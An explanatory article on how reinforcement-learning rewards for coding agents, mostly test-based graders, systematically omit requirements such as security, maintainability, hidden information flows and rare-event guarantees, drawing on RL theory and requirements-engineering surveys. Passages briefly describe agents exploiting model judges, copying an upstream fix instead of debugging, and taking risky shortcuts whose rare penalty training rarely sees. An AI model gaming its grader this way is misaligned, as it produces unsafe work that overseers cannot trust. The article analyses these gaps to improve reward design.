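# Which kinds of requirements reward signals systematically leave out

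## What a reward measures and what it can leave out

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, which researchers call the agent, by scoring what it tries. The training process gives each attempt a number, the reward, and adjusts the program's internal settings so that whatever earned a high number becomes more likely. Engineers have used forward motion as the reward for a walking robot and a win as the reward for a chess program. The current wave of reinforcement learning in language models began with OpenAI's o1, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, as Barber and Denain recount in an overview of the field for the research group Epoch AI.

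A reward for winning covers nearly everything people want from a chess program. A reward for correct output covers less of what people want from software, because they also want it to keep intruders out and make sense to the next programmer who opens the file. A reward includes only what someone has managed to measure, so it always leaves out some requirements. It is less obvious whether the same kinds are left out each time. If they are, it should be possible to predict which requirements a trained agent will leave unmet because meeting them would take effort or lower its score.

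### How a coding agent earns its reward

A training environment consists of a task, a setting in which the agent can work on it, and a grader that turns the attempt into a reward. Environments for coding agents usually start from a pull request, a proposed change to a code repository, that the project's maintainers accepted. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how software turns these pull requests into environments. The software separates the fix from its tests, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and packages the result so that an agent can work in it. The agent reads a description of the problem and edits the code, then a script runs the tests and returns pass or fail. The team keeps a task only if the script returns fail for the broken code and pass for the repaired code.

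The tests are of two sorts. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has done the job. Pass-to-pass tests succeed already and guard against damage to everything else. In what Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call the standard recipe, the agent cannot see the tests and the reward is the product of their results:

R = o₁ × o₂ × … × oₘ

Each o is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a single failure makes the whole reward 0.

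Training then compares attempts at the same task. Xu and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts and two pass. Each passing attempt gets 1 − 1/7, about +0.86, and its steps become more likely. Each failing attempt gets 0 − 2/7, about −0.29, and its steps become less likely. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

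Suppose one of the two passing patches writes customers' passwords into a log file and the other does not. Both get +0.86, so the safer patch scores no higher.

Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would not help here, because both formulas depend only on test results and give zero weight to a requirement that no test checks. The fraction also has its own problems, because one function may have a hundred trivial tests and another a single hard one, and when Xu and colleagues trained on the raw fraction, performance soon collapsed.

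Tests, a language model applying written criteria, or a person can grade the work. According to the Qwen Team, tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool but cover only "a thin layer of intent". Model judges cover more, but an agent learns to exploit them as it improves, and human experts cannot keep up with the volume. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and report that running the code is still the dominant method in practice. They add that correctness, security, efficiency and readability compete with one another and are hard to reduce to one number.

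### Kinds of requirement

A requirement is anything the people who set a task want to be true of the result, or of how the agent reached it, whether or not they wrote it down. The international standard definition is nearly as broad. *Requirement*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), gives it as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory". According to a note from the ISO 9000 quality standard in the same entry, satisfying a customer can depend on expectations that meet none of those three conditions.

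A cash machine has all four kinds of requirement discussed here. It must pay out the amount the customer keyed in, which is a functional requirement because it specifies what output a given input should produce. It should finish within twenty seconds, which is a non-functional requirement because it concerns how well the machine does its work. It should almost never debit an account without handing over the notes, perhaps less than once in a million withdrawals. This is a rare-event guarantee, a promise that something almost never happens or that the system behaves well in conditions that seldom arise. Finally, every operation, from withdrawals to PIN changes, must leave an entry in the same audit log, which is a cross-cutting concern because the rule doesn't belong to any single operation.

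The idea of cross-cutting goes back to *Aspect-Oriented Programming* (Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues, 1997). Programmers break a system into units of function, but some properties don't fit inside any one unit. For example, adding failure handling properly to a simple prototype requires many small changes throughout the code. The paper also describes an image-processing program whose plain version took 768 lines. A version with the same function that also used less memory and computation took 35,213 lines, because the optimisations affected the whole program. A test of one function covers only the part of such a property that falls inside that function, and a task made from one pull request usually comes with tests of the functions that the pull request changed.

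These kinds of requirements overlap. In *On Non-Functional Requirements*, Glinz rewords a single security requirement. "Prevent unauthorised access to customer data" is non-functional by every definition in the literature. So is a version that requires the probability of a successful intrusion to be below 10⁻⁵, which is also a rare-event guarantee. A version that requires the database to open customer records only to users with a valid name and password is functional. If that rule applies to every screen in the product, it is also cross-cutting.

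Industrial specifications also blur the line between functional and non-functional requirements. In *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016) classified 530 requirements labelled as non-functional, or as a specific quality, in 11 industrial specifications. They judged that 75% describe what the system does, such as restarting critical components after a failure, and 25% describe how it is built or represented, such as the operating system it must run on.

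Most non-functional requirements describe behaviour, which can in principle be tested. This weakens the explanation that rewards omit them because no test could capture them. Glinz focuses mainly on wording instead. A requirement with a number in it can be checked by measurement, while "easy to maintain" can't be checked directly until somebody translates it into something that can. If non-functional requirements turn out to be missing more often, the cause may be that people tend to word them vaguely.

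### How a requirement goes missing

Some requirements are never stated in the task. A description taken from a pull request often leaves out part of what the maintainers wanted, because that part was in project conventions or in conversations elsewhere. The Qwen Team found some instructions that were only a few words long and others that referred to private chat discussions the agent couldn't open. An unstated requirement can still affect the reward if a test happens to cover it, but the agent then has to guess what the requirement is.

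Other requirements are unchecked. The task states or clearly implies them, but the reward is the same whether or not the agent complies. For example, the specification for the cash machine gives twenty seconds, but no test times it. This gap seems to be harder to spot than a vague instruction. The Qwen Team built an automated judge of task quality and compared it with human annotators. The judge's best F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, out of 100) was about 95 on whether an instruction was clear, but 81 on whether the tests matched the instruction. Judging the match requires working out from the source code what the tests exercise.

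The remaining requirements are inexpressible, meaning that a reward of the form in use cannot represent them, however carefully someone writes it. Consider a grader that checks only the final state of the repository, as test-based graders typically do. Suppose one agent works out a fix by debugging, and another finds the original pull request online and copies it. If both end with identical files, any function of those files gives them the same score, so adding tests cannot distinguish them. To reward honest debugging, the designers have to change what the grader receives, for instance by adding the record of the agent's commands, as the Qwen Team did. Theorists have also proved more general limits.

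The distinction matters because each kind of missing requirement needs a different fix. Better instructions help with an unstated requirement but not with an unchecked one, which needs a new check. A requirement that the reward can't express needs a different kind of reward.

Graders also make the opposite mistake and fail an attempt for lacking something that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples from a benchmark of 500 tasks that uses the same kind of hidden tests. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution with a differently named helper crashes before any test runs. OpenAI calls such tests narrow. It calls other tests wide, such as those for a task about a number-theory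 function. The description covers only one problem, a missing root, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests check all of them.

The wide case is less clear-cut than the narrow one because somebody did want the other two fixes, even though the task description did not ask for them. Still, when a grader requires more than the task description does, it fails good work, and training discourages that work. An omission instead lets bad work pass, and training reinforces it. The same grader can make both errors, and audits that count "faulty tests" without separating the two do not show how much the reward leaves out.

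### A question that a count can answer

For each kind of requirement, the omission rate is the share of its requirements that do not affect the reward:

omission rate = requirements of that kind with no effect on the reward ÷ all requirements of that kind

Here, omissions count as random if rewards leave out every kind of requirement at the same rate. Knowing that a requirement concerns security, for example, would then not help predict whether the reward covers it.

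One reasonable way to check whether a requirement affects the reward is to take the reference solution, the known good answer to the task, change it so that it breaks only that requirement, and run the grader again. If the reward stays the same, the grader omits that requirement, or at least misses the way the auditor chose to break it. A requirement can also be included but barely matter, as when the reward is the fraction of tests passed and only one test in two hundred covers the requirement.

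A hypothetical online shop feature lets customers export their order history to a file. It has 12 requirements, and its tests check five of them.

| Kind | Requirement | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The file contains every order in the chosen dates | Yes |
| Functional | Columns follow the documented order | Yes |
| Functional | Names containing commas come through intact | Yes |
| Functional | An empty date range gives a file with headings only | Yes |
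| Functional | Times appear in the customer's own time zone | Yes |
| Functional | Cancelled orders carry a mark | No |
| Non-functional | 100,000 orders export within 30 seconds | No |
| Non-functional | Nobody can guess the download link | No |
| Non-functional | A programmer can add a column by editing one file | No |
| Cross-cutting | The shop's usual access rules apply | No |
| Cross-cutting | Errors go to the shop's common log in its usual format | No |
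| Rare-event | Fewer than one export in a million is cut short yet looks complete | No |

The reward omits one of the six functional requirements and all six requirements of other kinds. There are C(12,5) = 792 ways to choose five requirements from the 12, and C(6,5) = 6 of them include only functional ones. If the five had been picked at random, the chance of this result would have been 6/792, or about 0.8%. A random pick would include 2.5 functional requirements on average.

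So luck is a poor explanation, but the figure is sensitive to how the requirements are labeled. The shop presumably shows local times everywhere, so the time-zone rule could fairly be called cross-cutting. With that one label changed, the list has five functional requirements, and four of the five tested requirements are functional. The chance of a result at least that lopsided is 36/792, or 4.5%. Any real count therefore needs a rule for overlapping cases, fixed before anyone looks at the tests. It also needs many tasks, because with only one rare-event guarantee on the list, the omission rate for that kind can only be 0% or 100%.

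The larger difficulty is compiling the list of requirements. The example supplies all 12, but in a real project an auditor has to compile them and may forget the same ones the test writer forgot. The Qwen Team observes that people often cannot spell out their full expectations until a counterexample exposes an omission. Suppose the auditor of the export feature never thinks of the access rules, the common log, the truncated files or the ease of adding a column. That leaves eight requirements, six of them functional, and the chance that five picked at random would all be functional rises to 6/56, about 11%. Most of the evidence for a pattern is then gone, even though the feature and its tests have not changed.

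Bias can also exaggerate the gap. An auditor who specialises in security could split "nobody can guess the download link" into ten items, find all ten untested and report a large gap. How finely to split a requirement is a judgement call. Eckhardt and colleagues had to split 97 entries in the specifications they studied into 337 requirements before classifying them. The best protection is a list of requirements from people who did not write the grader and did not know what it checks, such as a published security standard or reviewers' objections to earlier changes, though each of these sources has its own bias.

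## What a reward cannot express or detect

Reward signals would leave out some requirements even if designers forgot nothing, either because a reward of the usual form cannot represent them or because the failures they forbid are too rare to turn up in training. Theorists have derived several of these limits without studying real training environments. The limits mostly affect requirements about secrecy, harm to later work, trade-offs between qualities, and guarantees against rare events, rather than ordinary functional requirements. There is therefore reason to expect a pattern in what rewards leave out, even before counting omissions in real environments.

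### What it means for a reward to express a task

The standard theory treats the agent's world as a set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state with some probability, and its rule for choosing actions is its policy. A reward is scalar if it is a single number. It is Markovian if that number depends only on the current state and action, however the agent got there. Over an episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, the rewards add up to the return:

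G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. Training tries to raise the average return.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward function can express some tasks, although researchers often assume that a reward can express any goal. The paper also gives efficient methods for building the reward whenever one exists.

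In a weak sense, a reward expresses a task if the desired policy earns the highest return. Nearly every task passes this test, because designers can give a reward of 1 for the action that policy would take in each state and 0 for any other. But designers who already knew the right action in every state would hardly need to train an agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies, good and bad, in the order the designers would. They argue that the ranking of imperfect policies matters because training on a complex problem rarely finds the best one. The theorems below use this stricter test.

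### Several goals in one number

Suppose designers have several rewards, such as one for security and one for speed, and a rule for ranking policies by their averages on each. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

Many sensible rules cannot be expressed as a weighted sum of scores. For example, a rule might require at least 99% of an agent's patches to be free of known vulnerabilities and rank agents that meet this standard by the speed of their code. Between an agent at 90% and one at 95%, the rule ranks the second higher however slow its code is, so speed must have a weight of zero. Between agents at 99.2% and 99.6%, only speed counts, so security must also have a weight of zero. But a sum with both weights at zero would rank all agents equally. Except in trivial cases, such as a threshold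 that every policy already meets, weighted sums cannot express thresholds, strict priorities or rules that judge a policy by its worst score.

The theorem concerns averages over many attempts. A rule about each attempt is easier to write, because the grader can give 0 to any vulnerable patch and a speed score to the rest. Coding environments often do this by multiplying test results together. But training then maximises the average of the combined score, which doesn't enforce the 99% standard. An agent with 97% secure patches and a speed score of 0.9 averages 0.873, and beats an agent with 99.5% secure patches and a speed score of 0.8, which averages 0.796.

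Constrained training avoids this by keeping the two rewards separate. A common method raises the penalty for insecurity while the agent is below the security threshold and lowers it while the agent is above. Skalse and Abate point to existing algorithms for thresholds and for strict priorities, and sketch a more general one for any smooth function of the averages. The limit therefore comes from using a single fixed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Constrained training still needs a way to measure security.

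### Risk and memory

People often prefer a safe result to a gamble with a slightly higher average. In an example from the same paper, one policy reliably earns 5 and another earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble averages 5.5, so ordinary training favors it. Economists usually model caution by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, to each payoff. The safe policy then scores higher, with √5 ≈ 2.24 against ½ × √11 ≈ 1.66 for the gamble.

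Skalse and Abate prove that this cannot be fixed by writing a new Markovian reward whose return is the square root of the old one if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it is in nearly all practice. If a new Markovian reward ranks every conceivable episode in the same order as the old one, its return must be the old return scaled and shifted, which leaves attitudes to risk unchanged. Under a square root, the tenth point is worth less than the first, so the value of a step depends on how much the agent has already earned, and a Markovian reward cannot depend on that history.

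The theorem restricts rewards very little when an agent can reach each state in only one way, because the state then contains the history and a reward can follow any curve. This exception matters for language models because it covers a coding agent whose state is its whole transcript, provided the grader scores the attempt once at the end. A pass/fail reward doesn't benefit, though, because it takes only two values, and any rising curve through two points has the same effect as a straight line.

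When a reward lacks the history it needs, designers can add it. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, attach a small finite-state machine to the reward. Suppose an agent must run the test suite after its last edit. The machine needs two states, "tested" and "edited since the last test". Testing moves it to the first, editing moves it to the second, and submitting earns a reward only in "tested". *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as supplying enough memory to make the reward Markovian again. It also notes that the original design outputs fixed numbers and so cannot represent noisy rewards. A reward machine follows one run at a time, so it does not help with requirements about averages over many runs.

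### What could have happened

An instruction such as "you should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to keep returning possible, but not to actually return. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal.

Suppose a robot must always be able to get back to its charger. In one building the storeroom door swings both ways, and in another it locks behind whoever enters. Entering the storeroom is harmless in the first building and a violation in the second, but an ordinary reward assigns the same number to the same state and action in both. The theorem generalises this example. For any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies exactly as the modal task does, but no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the task doesn't depend on the environment.

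Designers who know the building can list the rooms that trap the robot. Skalse and Abate object that making such a list takes detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is not supposed to need. Their objection presumably matters more when the training environments are more varied, since a list is feasible for one warehouse but much less so for ten thousand code repositories.

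Several software requirements resemble modal tasks. "Nobody can guess the download link" and "a programmer can add a column by editing one file" are both about what somebody could do, and an ordinary attempt includes no intruder or later programmer. A grader can make some of these possibilities happen, for example by trying to guess the link, or by undoing a database change to see whether the old data comes back. Researchers have also built training methods that discourage side effects, which Skalse and Abate count as solving certain modal tasks. These remedies change what the grader does or receives.

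### Failures that one run cannot reveal

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes requirements on each run of a system from requirements on the whole set of its runs. Access control applies to each run, because an auditor can check every operation in a single run against the rights of whoever requested it. The rule "do not write to the network after reading a file" also applies to each run. A requirement on the set of runs is called a hyperproperty, and secrecy is the standard example.

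In one of their examples, a program prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, and nothing determines which it chooses. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A second program always prints the secret, which violates the policy. If the secret is 1 and the output is 1, either program could have produced that run, so no score computed from the run can distinguish them. The leak can be detected only by changing the secret and comparing the outputs.

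All the information-flow policies that Clarkson and Schneider examined are hyperproperties, though they caution that the field has no agreed definition of such policies. Some performance requirements are hyperproperties too. One example is "the mean response time over all runs is under one second", because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are.

A grader can run a coding agent's program many times within a single attempt by the agent, so a reward can penalize leaks that only show up when runs are compared. For example, a password-reset page might give the same message for every email address but take 300 milliseconds for registered addresses and 40 for the rest. The page would pass an ordinary test that submits one address and checks the message. A test that submits one address of each kind and compares the times would catch the leak, and its result could go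 into the reward. A test suite that only compares each output with a fixed expected answer will not check for such leaks.

Requirements on the agent's own behaviour are harder, because checking them means comparing separate attempts. For example, an agent should give equally good advice to men and women when sex is irrelevant to the question. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that standard training does not enforce this because it compares answers to the same prompt with each other, but not with answers to the matching prompt about somebody else. In their experiments, standard reinforcement learning raised overall quality but also widened the differences between demographic groups.

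Their remedy is a reward on matched pairs of prompts. If μ and μ′ are the average rewards for the two versions, training also reduces

½(μ − μ′)²

The method adjusts the reward of each answer. When answers to one version of a prompt have the higher average reward, it reduces the credit for better-than-average answers to that version and increases it for those to the other. The model that grades the answers may also be biased towards one version. The researchers found that their grader scored the same response higher under prompts that mentioned white or male people. Their refined method therefore swaps the demographic words and scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. Using about 2,500 matched pairs, they reduced the differences while preserving overall quality.

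Comparison can also cover several agents acting together. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) turns a logical formula about several runs into a reward. In its example, a firefighter and a medic must stay within two cells of each other. The method scores each moment as 3 minus the distance between them, then takes the lowest score over the run. Distances of 1, 2 and 4 score 2, 1 and −1, so the result is −1. *HyPOLE* (2026) extends the approach to agents that observe only part of their surroundings.

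These methods show that the barrier applies only to rewards that score each run alone. But Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026) note in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a system of the kind used in reinforcement learning satisfies general probabilistic hyperproperties. They also identify a useful class that a computer can check, often quickly, including whether a system reaches a given state with equal probability from two starting points. Whether or not a requirement belongs to this class, a grader that compares a sample of runs can find a leak but can't certify that there are none.

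### Costs that arrive after the episode

A reward that stops at the end of an episode does not count anything that happens later. Suppose an agent copies a block of code into a new file when it could have reorganised the original. This saves the agent twenty minutes, but each of the next ten people to change that code loses five. Those fifty minutes are lost after the episode ends, so they do not affect the reward. If both versions pass the same tests, they earn the same reward, unless there is a penalty for time or length, in which case the copy earns more.

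Longer episodes are one remedy. If the agent must make ten successive changes to the same repository, messy early changes can lower its later rewards. Discounting weakens this effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward from a second task that begins 500 steps later counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of an immediate one. Designers can set γ close to 1 or leave discounting out, but the agent must then learn from longer runs, in which it is harder to tell which action caused which result.

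The other remedy is to estimate now how much harder a change will make later work, for example by measuring duplicated code or by giving a second agent a follow-up task. Work on side effects, which Skalse and Abate cite, includes a method that accounts for future tasks during training. Someone must still guess which future tasks matter. Some rewards can therefore account for harm to later work, but a reward based only on the tests for one pull request leaves it out.

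### Rare failures

The arithmetic of rare events applies to any reward, however expressive. If a failure occurs in each episode with probability p, independently of the others, one episode is clean with probability 1 − p, and n episodes are all clean with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a failure happens once in 10,000 episodes and an agent trains for 5,000, the chance that the failure never appears in training is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%. When it never appears, the agent never incurs the penalty, so the size of the penalty makes no difference.

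The same formula gives the amount of testing that a guarantee needs. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean episodes that such a run would have had at most a 5% chance if the rate really were p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996. Conversely, n clean episodes support a claim that the rate is below about 3/n. For the cash machine, testers need about three million clean withdrawals to support the claim that fewer than one in a million debits an account without paying out. If they allow one failure, they need about 4.7 million withdrawals.

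Engineers met this problem in aircraft long before it came up in machine learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission. Observing even one failure would take about 1.14 million years on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The expected time falls to 1.32 years if a system handles one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, but real-time systems seldom offer such favourable conditions.

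Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t hours without failure. The probability that it survives a further s hours is t/(t + s), so a thousand hours without failure justify only even odds on another thousand. Strong prior evidence can justify more confidence, but that confidence then comes mostly from the prior evidence and not from the test.

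They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any one of these faults would almost certainly escape testing, but a system with many of them can still fail fairly often.

#### When the penalty is too small

Seeing the failure isn't always enough. Suppose a shortcut raises the reward by g in every episode but with probability p causes a failure that costs L. Its average effect is

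g − pL

The shortcut increases expected reward whenever its gain g exceeds the expected penalty pL. With p = 0.0001, L = 100 and g = 0.02, the expected penalty is 0.01, so the shortcut adds 0.01 per episode on average, and an agent that learns perfectly from this reward will take it.

Pass/fail rewards make the problem much worse. L, the reward lost to a failure, is at most 1 because the reward can only fall from 1 to 0. A shortcut that raises the pass rate by two percentage points therefore increases expected reward unless it causes the failure more than 2% of the time.

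Raising L above 200 would make the shortcut in the example lose reward on average, but large, rare penalties make training noisy. At L = 1,000, the shortcut loses an average of 0.08 per episode, while the penalty has a standard deviation of about 10. The average loss would reach twice its standard error only after about 62,500 episodes. There is a 61% chance that the penalty never occurs in the first 5,000 episodes, leaving only the gain in the reward.

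Risk-averse training gives the worst episodes more weight. Suppose it maximises the average reward over the worst 1% of episodes. At L = 100, all the failures fall in that 1%, so their expected loss there is 0.0001 × 100 ÷ 0.01 = 1, far above the gain of 0.02. This solves the weighting problem, but only for failures that appear in the sample.

#### Goals with no time limit

Engineers write goals involving "never" and "eventually" in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that an agent can learn a goal in this language with a guarantee only if the goal's truth is settled within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee means that a finite amount of experience makes a nearly optimal policy highly likely in every possible environment. An agent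 can therefore learn "no leak in the next 1,000 steps" with this guarantee, but not "never leak."

Their proof uses two environments that look alike. In one, action A eventually leads to safety and action B to disaster, and in the other the roles are reversed. Each try has only a probability p of revealing which is which. Until that happens the agent can only guess. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ, it needs at least

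N ≥ log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − p)

tries. For δ = 0.05 and p = 0.0001 this is about 23,000. Since p is unknown and could be smaller still, no fixed N is enough for every environment. The result holds even if the learner can begin each try from any state it likes.

There are ways around this, but each has a drawback. Designers can supply a minimum value for p, if they know one, or settle for a goal with a deadline. They can also use discounted rewards. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) confirms that these are learnable and extends the guarantee to a wider class of goals. But discounting makes a goal learnable by giving the distant future almost no weight, so a requirement that something never happen becomes closer to a requirement that it not happen soon.

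#### Making rare cases common

Failures are often rare because they require an unusual condition that testers can create. Suppose a network connection drops during one export in 10,000, and the export code then produces a truncated file one time in 100. The overall failure rate is one in a million. Showing that the rate is below that by testing ordinary exports takes three million clean runs. If testers cut the connection on purpose, they only need to show that fewer than one in 100 of those exports fails, which takes about 300 clean runs. They also need to know how often connections drop in normal use, and that no other condition causes the same failure.

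The method also helps in training. If a shortcut is dangerous only under some condition, and designers make that condition common enough to raise p from 0.0001 to 0.1, the expected penalty in the earlier example rises from 0.01 to 10. The penalty then outweighs the shortcut's benefit, and the agent meets the failure hundreds of times in 5,000 episodes. These training frequencies are deliberately unrealistic. If designers reweighted the episodes to match real frequencies, the agent would still have more examples to learn from, but the expected penalty would fall back to 0.01 and the shortcut would be worth taking again.

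Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that computing power has made very long tests more practical since the 1990s, and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. They argue that the doubt now concerns the test equipment, especially whatever decides that an answer is right. For a trained agent, that is the grader. If the grader cannot recognise a failure, three million episodes with no reported failure are little evidence that the agent avoids it.

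A mathematical proof can cover every input without sampling any, so it is the main alternative where sampling would take impractically many trials. Littlewood and Strigini cautioned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. No redesign of the reward lets an agent learn from experience about a failure that its experience gives no sign of. Stress tests and proofs can address such a failure only under conditions that somebody thought to include.

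## Which requirements people fail to write down: evidence from requirements engineering

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering that finds out what people need from a system and records it so that others can build and check the system. Researchers in the field have long asked companies what gets left out. The companies' answers matter for reward signals because whoever writes a grader usually works from somebody's description of the task. If the description omits a requirement, the grader will cover it only by luck or because the grader's author thought of it independently.

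### How often requirements go unstated

Much of the data comes from NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering"), a series of international surveys that began in 2012. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports on the 2014/15 round. The team invited one person per company, or one per business unit in large companies, and 228 companies in 10 countries completed the questionnaire. Respondents rated how far 21 problems from earlier studies applied to their own projects, picked the five most critical, and described the causes in their own words.

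Survey respondents most often put "incomplete and/or hidden requirements" among their top five problems (109 respondents, or 48%), followed by poor communication with the customer (93). Of the 109, 43 said that missing requirements had been a major cause of a project's failure. Incomplete or hidden requirements ranked in the top three for agile and plan-driven companies of every size. Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues explain in *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (2016) that the survey combines the two because a specification is often incomplete precisely when some requirements stayed hidden. Respondents in Austria and Brazil who rated the two separately gave similar answers for both.

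Respondents gave 91 causes for missing requirements, and no single cause stood out. About a third concerned what the team had to work with, such as stakeholders who didn't understand their own business needs. Another third concerned methods, and 29% concerned people. The most common individual causes were weak qualifications and lack of experience, at about 9% each, followed by time pressure at 5%.

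The survey shows that omission is common, but not which kinds of requirement people omit, because an inexperienced analyst in a hurry could forget a feature as easily as a security rule. One of the 21 problems, "unclear / unmeasurable non-functional requirements", missed the top ten, so at most 42 respondents (18%) chose it. That figure doesn't show how often people omit non-functional requirements, because someone whose specification left out security altogether would probably have chosen "incomplete" instead.

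### Which qualities go undocumented

The 2018 round of NaPiRE distinguished between kinds of requirement. Robiolo, Scott and colleagues (2019), in *Technical Debt and Waste in Non-Functional Requirements Documentation*, analysed 398 responses to two of the survey's questions. One asked which of eight qualities were particularly important to the respondent's project, and the other which kinds of non-functional requirement the respondent explicitly considered in the documentation.

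Robiolo and colleagues give the number who called a quality important but did not document it as a share of all 398 respondents. On that measure maintainability and reliability come first, at 31% each. But a quality that few people consider important can't score highly, however often those few neglect it. Dividing by the number who called the quality important comes closer to an omission rate:

| Quality | Called it important | Of these, did not document it | Share |
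|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 107 | 68 | 64% |
| Portability | 77 | 46 | 60% |
| Maintainability | 228 | 123 | 54% |
| Reliability | 239 | 122 | 51% |
| Compatibility | 169 | 70 | 41% |
| Security | 205 | 80 | 39% |
| Performance | 233 | 90 | 39% |
| Usability | 255 | 97 | 38% |

The overall rate is 46%. Sampling error is six or seven percentage points either way for the larger groups and nine to eleven for safety and portability, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the spread. The four qualities at the top mostly matter late or seldom, after the software fails, when it runs on a different machine, or when somebody has to change the code. By contrast, slow or confusing software annoys people the first time they use it.

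Security doesn't fit this explanation. Break-ins are rare, yet respondents documented security about as reliably as performance. Another 59 respondents documented security without calling it particularly important, a higher number than for any other quality. Perhaps customers, regulators or company templates require a section on security regardless of what the project team thinks.

The table has several weaknesses. Someone who ticked "security" may have written down one security requirement out of twenty. Robiolo and colleagues suggest that teams may leave maintainability to general good coding practice, and that respondents may have considered only their own project's documents. Results also varied by type of system. Among all respondents who built business information systems, 37% called maintainability important but left it undocumented, compared with 20% of those who built embedded systems.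 *A study on reported under-documented non-functional requirements* (2025), a later analysis of the same survey, found no uniform pattern in which qualities respondents considered important. The most serious weakness is that the analysis has no comparable figure for functional requirements.

#### What architects write down

*Non-Functional Requirements in Software Architecture Practice* (Ameller, Ayala and colleagues, 2012) reports interviews with 13 software architects at 12 organisations in Spain, each about a single project. Nine had documented no non-functional requirements. One of the nine had received the functional requirements as diagrams and use cases, with no mention of anything else. Another architect said a business analyst wrote up the customer's functional requirements in detail.

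In ten of the 13 projects, the architect alone decided the non-functional requirements. The client led in the other three, which were all outsourced. The sample is small and most of the projects were for non-critical systems, so the figure of nine out of 13 is a poor estimate for the industry. But an earlier study by Borg and colleagues, which Ameller and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. Fourteen people at two Swedish companies described a focus on functions that left other requirements vague and sometimes ignored.

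Companies write down more of their requirements when they hand the work to another company. *An investigation of how quality requirements are specified in industrial practice* examines a specification of 2,178 requirements for a mobile phone subcontractor. Of these, 827 (38%) concern quality, and 56% of the quality requirements include a number.

What gets written down also varies with a team's process. Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *On the Distinction of Functional and Quality Requirements in Practice*, surveyed 103 practitioners and found that 12% documented no quality requirements, the paper's term for most of what others call non-functional requirements. Every respondent with a plan-driven process documented some, compared with 77% of those with an agile process, which relies more on conversation. *A qualitative study on non-functional requirements in agile software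 development* also cites reports that agile teams neglect these requirements and keep too little documentation to capture them. A coding task that consists of a short issue and a pull request is closer to agile work than to the phone specification.

Maintainability also scores poorly on other measures. Poort, Martens and colleagues (2012) found in *How architects see non-functional requirements* that architects quantified and verified modifiability considerably less than other qualities. In the 11 industrial specifications that Eckhardt and colleagues classified, 104 of the 530 requirements concerned security and only 24 concerned maintainability. Yet slightly more NaPiRE respondents called maintainability important than called security important. This comparison is rough because the two studies covered different companies and one sentence about maintainability can apply to a whole system.

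Guarantees about rare events were even less common. Only 18 of the 530 requirements used probabilities, although four of the 11 specifications were for railway systems. One of the 18 set a minimum average time between dangerous failures.

In 1993 Robyn Lutz published an analysis of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered a spacecraft arose most often from gaps between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft.

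### What customers take for granted

In 1984 Noriaki Kano, a Japanese specialist in quality management, and his colleagues offered an explanation for why important requirements go unmentioned. They sorted a product's qualities by how they affect customers. Some qualities, such as a car's fuel economy, steadily increase satisfaction as they improve. Others delight customers who didn't expect them. "Must-be" qualities, such as working brakes, don't please customers when present but anger them when absent.

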